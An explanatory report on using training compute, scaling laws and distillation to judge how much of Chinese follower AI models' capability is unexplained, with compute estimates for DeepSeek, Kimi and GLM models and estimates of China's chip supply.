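# Using training compute and scaling laws to judge how much of a follower AI model's capability is unexplained

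## The inference from compute to unexplained capability

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The most capable models released by a given date make up the frontier. A follower model comes from a lab that trails the frontier and usually has less compute. Many of the best-known follower models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

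Some follower models score close to the frontier on far less compute, and people disagree about why. They mostly credit either more efficient methods or distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The argument intensified in early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a chatbot that rivalled the best-known American ones on what the company said was a fraction of the computing power. Quanta Magazine recounted the accusations that soon followed, that DeepSeek had used distillation to obtain knowledge from OpenAI's proprietary o1 model. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official says Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers say it is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

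Analysts who want to put a number on the matter usually reason in four steps:

1. Estimate the compute that went into training the follower model.
2. Predict, from the record of other models, what capability that much compute should buy at that date.
3. Measure the capability the follower model has.
4. Explain the difference.

The residual, or unexplained capability, is the follower model's measured capability minus the capability expected from its training compute. The size of the residual does not by itself favour one cause over another, so explaining it requires a further claim about causes.

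### Compute and what it should buy

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Most estimates still start from the rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Computing the model's prediction takes two of the six, and working out how to correct it takes about four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

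An estimate of this kind covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. It leaves out the lab's research compute, which includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. The roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model was the cost of one run. A compute gap, the frontier's compute divided by the follower's, can likewise refer to final runs or to total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a country with a large disadvantage in total compute can still train a competitive model by concentrating what it has on a few priority projects.

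Analysts predict a model's capability from its training compute using a scaling law, a fitted relation between compute and performance. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance as loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. They found that loss follows a power law, falling in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 percent. This pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

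Arguments about follower models use test scores rather than loss, because few people outside a lab care about loss. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. On a suitable scale, capability therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope of that line, called the scaling slope or k, is the rise in measured capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

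The line also moves over time. Labs find better methods and data, so a fixed capability needs less compute each year, which is called algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

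Later estimates of the yearly factor are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times and possibly ten or more, but also reports that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly an order of magnitude. For labs catching up to a level others have already reached, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of 60×. Estimating a model's expected capability therefore requires its release date as well as its training compute, and the choice of yearly factor can affect the result more than either.

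### A toy example

Suppose a follower lab trains a model on 1 unit of compute, and it performs as well on tests as models that other labs trained on 6 units at the same date with ordinary methods. If k is 5 points on some capability scale, using 6 units instead of 1 should add 5 × ln 6, or about 9 points, so the residual is about 9 points.

The residual is hard to compare across scales because 9 points on one may be 2 or 40 on another. Analysts therefore restate it as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute would have produced the same gain. Dividing the residual by k and taking the exponential gives a multiplier of 6 here, meaning the follower lab's result usually takes six times the compute it used.

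*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formalizes the idea as compute-equivalent gain. If training method A′ with compute C/f(C) matches method A with compute C, then f(C) is the multiplier. The multiplier depends on C because some improvements help more as training runs grow. A sixfold gain on a small run may be a threefold or tenfold gain on a large one, so a multiplier estimated at the follower's scale may not hold at the frontier's.

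Release dates can change the estimate just as much. Suppose the 6-unit models came out a year before the follower model, and that methods across the field improve threefold a year. Anyone training a year later should then need only 2 units to match them, so the residual shrinks from sixfold to twofold. If methods improve sixfold a year, the residual disappears.

Amodei reasoned this way about DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse on the scaling curve than American models from about a year earlier. Together, these factors imply that a model would be "on trend" if it cost one-eighth as much to train as those models. He concluded that V3 was at best on trend, and he took no position on whether DeepSeek had used distillation. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek,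 and his argument relies on a guess, so it is weak evidence about V3. But it does show that accounting for falling costs in the prediction can leave no residual to explain.

### Two senses of distillation

The meaning of "distillation" has changed, and the change affects what an outsider can do. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that would take little compute to run. A network that classifies images assigns a probability to every class. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns nearly all of the probability to the right class, a tiny amount to "garbage truck" and far less to "carrot". These small probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues trained the small network, the student, to match all of the large network's probabilities,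 after flattening them so that the small values counted for more.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, without measures against overfitting, and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

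In policy debate, distillation now means training a model on any outputs of a stronger model, usually finished text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this an abuse of terminology, since the student model never sees the stronger model's full probabilities. An outside developer can easily do this looser kind of distillation by sending questions to a commercial model and keeping the answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

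Much distillation is uncontroversial. For example, Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Distillation complicates the compute estimate in either sense. The teacher's developer used compute to train the teacher, and none of it is included in the student's final run. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits capability against final-run compute, excludes distilled models.

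### What could fill a residual

At least six things could produce the sixfold residual in the toy example.

- Undercounted compute. The lab may have trained on more tokens than the analyst assumed, or used chips that nobody outside knew about.
- Inflated scores. Labs can tune a model to popular tests, and a test suite can miss what a follower model does badly. The Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that one Kimi model from Moonshot AI ranked fourth in the world under the old test suite of the firm Artificial Analysis. It ranks twelfth under the new one, which has harder engineering and science tasks and more unpublished questions.
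- A wrong scaling law. If k is really 9 points and the analyst uses 5, a 9-point residual looks like a sixfold multiplier when it should be 2.7.
- Efficiency gains of the lab's own, such as a better architecture, cleaner data or a better training recipe.
- Copied ideas. Researchers talk, change employers and reconstruct methods from public hints. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, the first of the type.
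- Distillation.

Anthropic alleged only the last of these in February 2026 (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026), as did the White House in April (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026).

Other lists of channels from American to Chinese labs mostly fit under these headings. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, name smuggled chips, which would show up as undercounted compute; espionage and returning researchers, which bring copied ideas; and training environments bought from outside suppliers, which work like better data. Theft of a finished model, which Toner discusses, is a separate case because the thief gets the full capability without any training run. Distillation, by contrast, can only speed up or replace parts of a training process that the follower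 lab must still carry out.

Several causes can act together, and their effects multiply. If a lab used twice the estimated compute, had methods of its own worth a factor of 1.5, and gained a factor of 2 from distillation, its residual would be sixfold, the same as if distillation alone had produced all of it.

More data does not automatically pull the causes apart. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted 809 models with the equation

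Y = β₀ + β_c log(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where Y is a transformed test score, C is training compute, δ_t is the progress all developers share in period t, ν_j is the advantage of developer j, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. Each of the last three terms converts into a compute multiplier. But ν_j takes in engineering skill, good datasets, fine-tuning strategies and teacher models alike. A developer that distils consistently and a developer with excellent engineers get the same kind of coefficient.

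Epoch AI points out that an efficiency gain narrows the gap between follower and frontier only if it helps the follower more. If every lab adopts a technique, expected capability rises for all of them and a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Distillation from frontier models favors followers more than most candidate explanations do, since frontier labs have no stronger outside model to learn from. Published methods give followers little relative advantage because frontier labs read the same papers.

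### Why the answer matters

The United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, and American companies try to stop competitors from distilling their models. How much each policy can achieve depends on what accounts for the part of a follower model's capability that its training compute doesn't explain.

If the unexplained capability comes mostly from distillation, chip controls may be working. In that case, the follower lab could not have reached its level on its own compute, and access to American models undermines the controls. Anthropic takes this view and complains that people have "incorrectly taken" the Chinese labs' advances as evidence that export controls are ineffective. The company supports those controls and sells the models being distilled, so it has an interest in the answer. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also describes distillation as a partial way around chip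 restrictions, but acknowledges disagreement over how much it helps.

If efficiency gains explain the residual, restricting access to models changes little, because the follower lab would have done nearly as well without that access. Chip controls could still matter. Amodei argues that labs spend whatever they save through efficiency on training more capable models, so the number of chips still limits how far they get. If the follower's compute was undercounted, that would point to smuggling and overseas rental as the problem. If its scores are inflated, it is further behind than it looks.

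The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. It also says Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule has restricted since November 19. Both accounts come from anonymous sources. If they are accurate, these labs depend on both distillation and chips, and a policy based on only one would miss part of the effect.

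Toner thinks the public evidence leaves it unclear how large a role distillation plays, but that distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese labs can follow so closely. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise calls it "likely only a partial factor". Toner also warned the senators against overestimating its role, because tighter controls on model access also block legitimate customers, and a narrow focus on distillation can draw effort away from protecting model weights and research secrets.

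## Estimating the compute of a final training run

Labs rarely publish a full account of the FLOP in a training run, so analysts estimate the number from other details the lab has disclosed. They can count the operations needed to train the model on its data, or the operations the chips could have performed in the hours they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the research group's database of models, recommends the first method where possible, because the second usually requires assuming how busy the chips were.

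### The two formulas

Counting operations extends the rule of thumb from the previous section:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, a design that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI use. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Using the total would overstate the compute 18-fold.

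The formula leaves out the compute a language model uses to compare each token with earlier ones in the same text. That compute depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. The omission is usually small, but it grows when a lab trains on very long documents.

The chip method uses different inputs:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a given time, and utilization is the share of that peak the run achieved. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying that time by a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30 percent gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming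 50 percent instead gives 1.35 × 10²². When the chip-hours are known, a wrong guess about utilization seldom changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough data to try both formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

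The company also reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections between chips but the same computing speed. Each chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported hours. The claimed run needs 33 percent of that, which is within the usual range.

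For comparison, Meta gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, puts the run at 30.8 million chip-hours. On H100s, these figures imply a utilization of about 35 percent. DeepSeek could therefore have reached its low total without getting unusually many operations out of each chip-hour. V3 needed about a tenth of the compute mainly because it uses 37 billion parameters per token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion.

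This check is looser than it looks from the 33 percent utilization. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high, and utilization is only about 17 percent of that peak. If DeepSeek had somehow reached 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, the same chip-hours would have been enough for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the claimed run, though they could not have been enough for a run ten times as large.

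All of this relies on DeepSeek's own figures for chip-hours and training tokens, and a lab that halved both numbers would pass the same test. Because DeepSeek released V3's weights, anyone can check the parameter count and how many parameters each token uses, but the weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on. Another lab could test the claim of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens by timing the published design on its own H800s, but it would still have to rely on DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens.

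So the cross-check shows that DeepSeek's account is consistent and physically plausible. It would catch a careless exaggeration, though not a careful one.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its claimed cost by multiplying the same chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, so 2.788 million hours come to $5.576 million. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, accounts for $5.328 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle cost another $238,000, and post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant, cost $10,000.

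DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects says it also excludes staff, electricity, the cost of owning a cluster, and work on an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model that supplied training data for V3. Interconnects guesses that the pre-training experiments alone used two to four times the compute of the reported run.

It is fair to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of another final run priced the same way. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. In early 2025, many people instead compared the $5.6 million with an American company's yearly spending on AI, which is not a fair comparison.

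### Models with less disclosure

Few labs provide the inputs for both methods. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Of these, 27 were open-weight releases, whose weights are public but whose training data and code mostly aren't. The documentation gave the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 and the training hardware for nine. None met the strict criterion for the compute of the final run. Llama 3.1, for example, failed it because Meta gave a FLOP figure without explaining how it had measured or estimated it.

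Islam and Zaman report that DeepSeek disclosed the hardware for V3 but not for V3.2 or V4-Flash. The first formula still works for the two newer models, but there is nothing to check its estimates against.

For closed models, outsiders usually lack the parameter count as well. They can piece together the hardware and training time from second-hand reports, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4, or work backwards from benchmark scores. For the second method, Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would match the closed model's scores. It then combines the result with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

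Inferring a model's training compute from its benchmark scores is risky when the aim is to find unexplained capability. If a closed lab's methods are three times as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve, the estimate will be three times too large, because the efficiency gain is counted as compute. A follower model with similar scores will then seem to have matched a much larger run than it did. Epoch AI tells analysts to leave such estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

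Epoch AI also rates its confidence in each entry. "Confident" means a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The rating describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. The labels are judgement calls. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as Likely.

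The best-known compute comparison between a follower and a frontier model is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which would mean that o1's final run used ten times as much compute. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little training. If o1's figure could be off by a factor of 31 and R1's by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the ratio runs from about a quarter to nearly 400. OpenAI's known resources make the low end unlikely, but the tenfold gap is still a rough estimate.

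### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens was made for pre-training, where the lab starts with a fixed body of text. Labs now follow pre-training with more and more reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

When a model trains on text it generates itself, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6. The standard formula counts only the training, so it misses a quarter of the total. It misses more if the lab discards some attempts. For example, a lab that trains on one attempt in four uses 8 FLOP per active parameter on generation for every 6 on training, so the true total is more than twice what the formula gives.

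This hardly mattered for V3, whose post-training took less than 0.2 percent of the chip-hours, but it matters for later models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Epoch AI's compute figure for R1 is about 18 percent higher than its figure for V3. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent comparison of DeepSeek's models, puts the post-training of V3.2 at more than 10 percent of its pre-training cost. According to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 inside 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model can try out tasks. Converting that count into FLOP would require knowing how much text the model wrote in each sandbox.

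Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, causes a similar undercount. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot AI used synthetic text to get more out of its best sources. The estimate includes the compute used to train K2 on that text but not the compute used to generate it. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of K2's size would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 percent of the total. The undercount becomes serious only if the lab uses a much larger model to write the text or discards most of the output.

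### Whether the teacher's compute counts

Epoch AI's estimates of a model's training compute include the compute of any pretrained model that the lab built on. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3.2 by further pre-training a model of the V3 design on about 0.94 trillion tokens, which needed roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only that stage would make V3.2 look like a frontier-class model trained on about a sixteenth of V3's compute.

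A teacher model is a harder case, because the student learns from its outputs without containing any of its weights. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on what the total is for. An estimate of whether a country cut off from foreign models could repeat the result should include it, since that country would need its own teacher, but a residual calculation should exclude the compute of an outside teacher.

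Suppose a follower lab trains a student with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and distils from a closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁵. If the analyst counts only the student's run, the residual includes whatever distillation contributed. If the analyst adds the teacher's compute, the student's total becomes 4.4 × 10²⁵, and the scaling law predicts a model slightly better than the teacher. The student probably falls short of that, so the residual turns negative and no longer shows the help the student received.

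Adding only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would be a compromise, but it would barely change the student's total. Generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher that has 500 billion active parameters takes about 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5 percent of the student's run in this example.

The compute used to train a teacher model should count toward the final model's total when the same lab trained the teacher. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. One final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. DeepSeek trained the specialists to make V4, so their compute belongs in V4's total, but the standard formula leaves it out when applied only to pre-training.

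Even in-house teachers can lead to double counting. DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from a model in its R1 series, and the R1 it released a month later was built on V3. Adding each model's full training compute to the other's would count the same pre-training run twice.

### Estimates for recent models

Epoch AI's published ratings, as of about the end of 2025, cover that year's follower models. For the 2026 models, marked with a dash in the table below, the estimates apply the first formula to pre-training only.

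| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inputs | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Reported by the lab | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | V3 plus later training | Confident |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 32 billion active parameters | Confident |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | | Likely |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Closed model | Speculative |
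| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Closed model | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 13 billion active, 32 trillion tokens | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 49 billion active, 33 trillion tokens | – |
| GLM-5 | about 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 billion active, 23 trillion tokens assumed | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 104 billion active, 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens assumed | – |

Many closed models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as unknown, so for much of the frontier there is no figure for the leading model to compare with a follower's.

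The two V4 estimates are the most reliable of the new ones because DeepSeek reports both inputs, which would normally earn them a rating of Confident under Epoch AI's rules. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, and V4-Flash used less than V3. The estimate for V4-Pro is 3 percent below 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act uses this threshold to identify models that pose systemic risks. If post-training added 10 percent to V4-Pro's compute, as it apparently did for V3.2, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

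The GLM-5 figure is less certain. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active, compared with 355 billion and 32 billion for GLM-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-4.5 implies about 23 trillion training tokens, and the table assumes that Z.AI used the same number for GLM-5. Each additional trillion tokens would add 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The estimate for K3 is the least certain. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that Moonshot AI announced the model on July 16, 2026, and released its weights and configuration ten days later. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so every trillion training tokens took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The low end of the range in the table assumes that K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, and the high end assumes as many as V4-Pro. The chip method does little to narrow this range, because an analyst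 has to know which chips did the training to look up their peak speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, Moonshot AI's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second vendor that the company doesn't name.

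## How much compute Chinese labs have

When a lab doesn't disclose the details of a training run, or outsiders doubt the details it gives, people look at how many chips the lab can access, because that limits how large the run could have been. But people dispute the chip counts, and most cover all of China rather than one lab.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, counts as about 0.15.

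### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a cluster that The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* calls "mere". The reported chip-hours would take a cluster of that size about 57 days. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. Fortune (2025) noted that Wang had framed the AI race as a war the United States must win.

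A few days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a more careful version in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put the H800s and H100s at about 10,000 each. The remaining 30,000 were apparently H20s, some perhaps still on order. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang had confused the whole generation with the H100, its best-known chip. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in writing.

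The mix of chips greatly affects total computing speed. Ten thousand H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s add up to 24,500 H100e, about half of what Wang's version implies. Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If the American chips were mostly H100s, the gap in computing speed was roughly twice the gap in chip count.

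Most of these chips would have been legal, since Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. If DeepSeek had H100s, those must have been smuggled, but Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with export controls. SemiAnalysis states its numbers as beliefs and refers readers to its own chip-tracking model. Amodei repeated the total as a report that might not be true. The claim of 50,000 chips therefore has one main source. The 10,000 H100s are the most sensitive part of the claim and the hardest to check, and DeepSeek would have good reason not to disclose banned chips.

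The claims of 2,048 and 50,000 chips can both be true, because the first is about one training run and the second is about a stock of chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. According to Patel and colleagues, the two companies keep these chips at several sites and use them for trading, research and serving users as well as training.

According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that these chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of its post-training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4, and thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still reserve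 Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### Where China's chips come from

Chinese companies get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad and buying Chinese chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates the total from all four sources at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide.

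| Channel | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Orders for Nvidia's H200 pending in April |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | No estimate yet |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | US licensing rule since November 19 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Huawei expected to add about 880,000 |

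A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

Other counts are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. This estimate is based on where chips ended up, so it leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports China's own figure for national capacity in June 2025, which was 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 800,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC expected that to reach roughly 1.05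 million by the end of the year. Both numbers are below the total for ChinaTalk's three channels inside China, which is about 1.8 million.

**Legal purchases.** This estimate has the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk's count includes about 198,000 A100s bought before the first export controls in October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s bought in the following year. DeepSeek's supposed 10,000 H800s would be about 9 percent of those sold to China. After October 2023, Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e. The H20 has fast memory and is good at serving users, but it contributes little to a training run.

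Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of compute smuggled into China: 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up known cases of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gives 700,000.

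The known cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90 percent. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other, at about 111,000 H100e, concerns the Singapore company Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

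The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. If the sellers' claims about their stock were accurate, about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI has since found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

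Nvidia denied for years that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement. Huang had a commercial interest in denying the smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

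Chinese labs can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing them, and US export rules generally allowed this until late 2026. ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented compute is just over a million H100 equivalents (H100e), which makes rental the largest channel, though its author calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". The largest item in the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The estimate also includes a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

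ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use chips rented overseas for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the overseas site. This objection is weak because chips mainly exchange data with each other inside one site during training. A reader of the article made a similar point and suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

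The Business Times reported that Moonshot AI expects delays if it loses its computing power abroad, which also suggests that rented chips matter for developing models. ChinaTalk's rental figure may already be too high because it predates the US rule of November 19, which requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips abroad.

Huawei is the main supplier of Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips come to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share reaches 6 percent. CFR, a think tank that argues for keeping the export controls, also gets 4 percent, using the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips. Other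 Chinese suppliers are growing too. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026).

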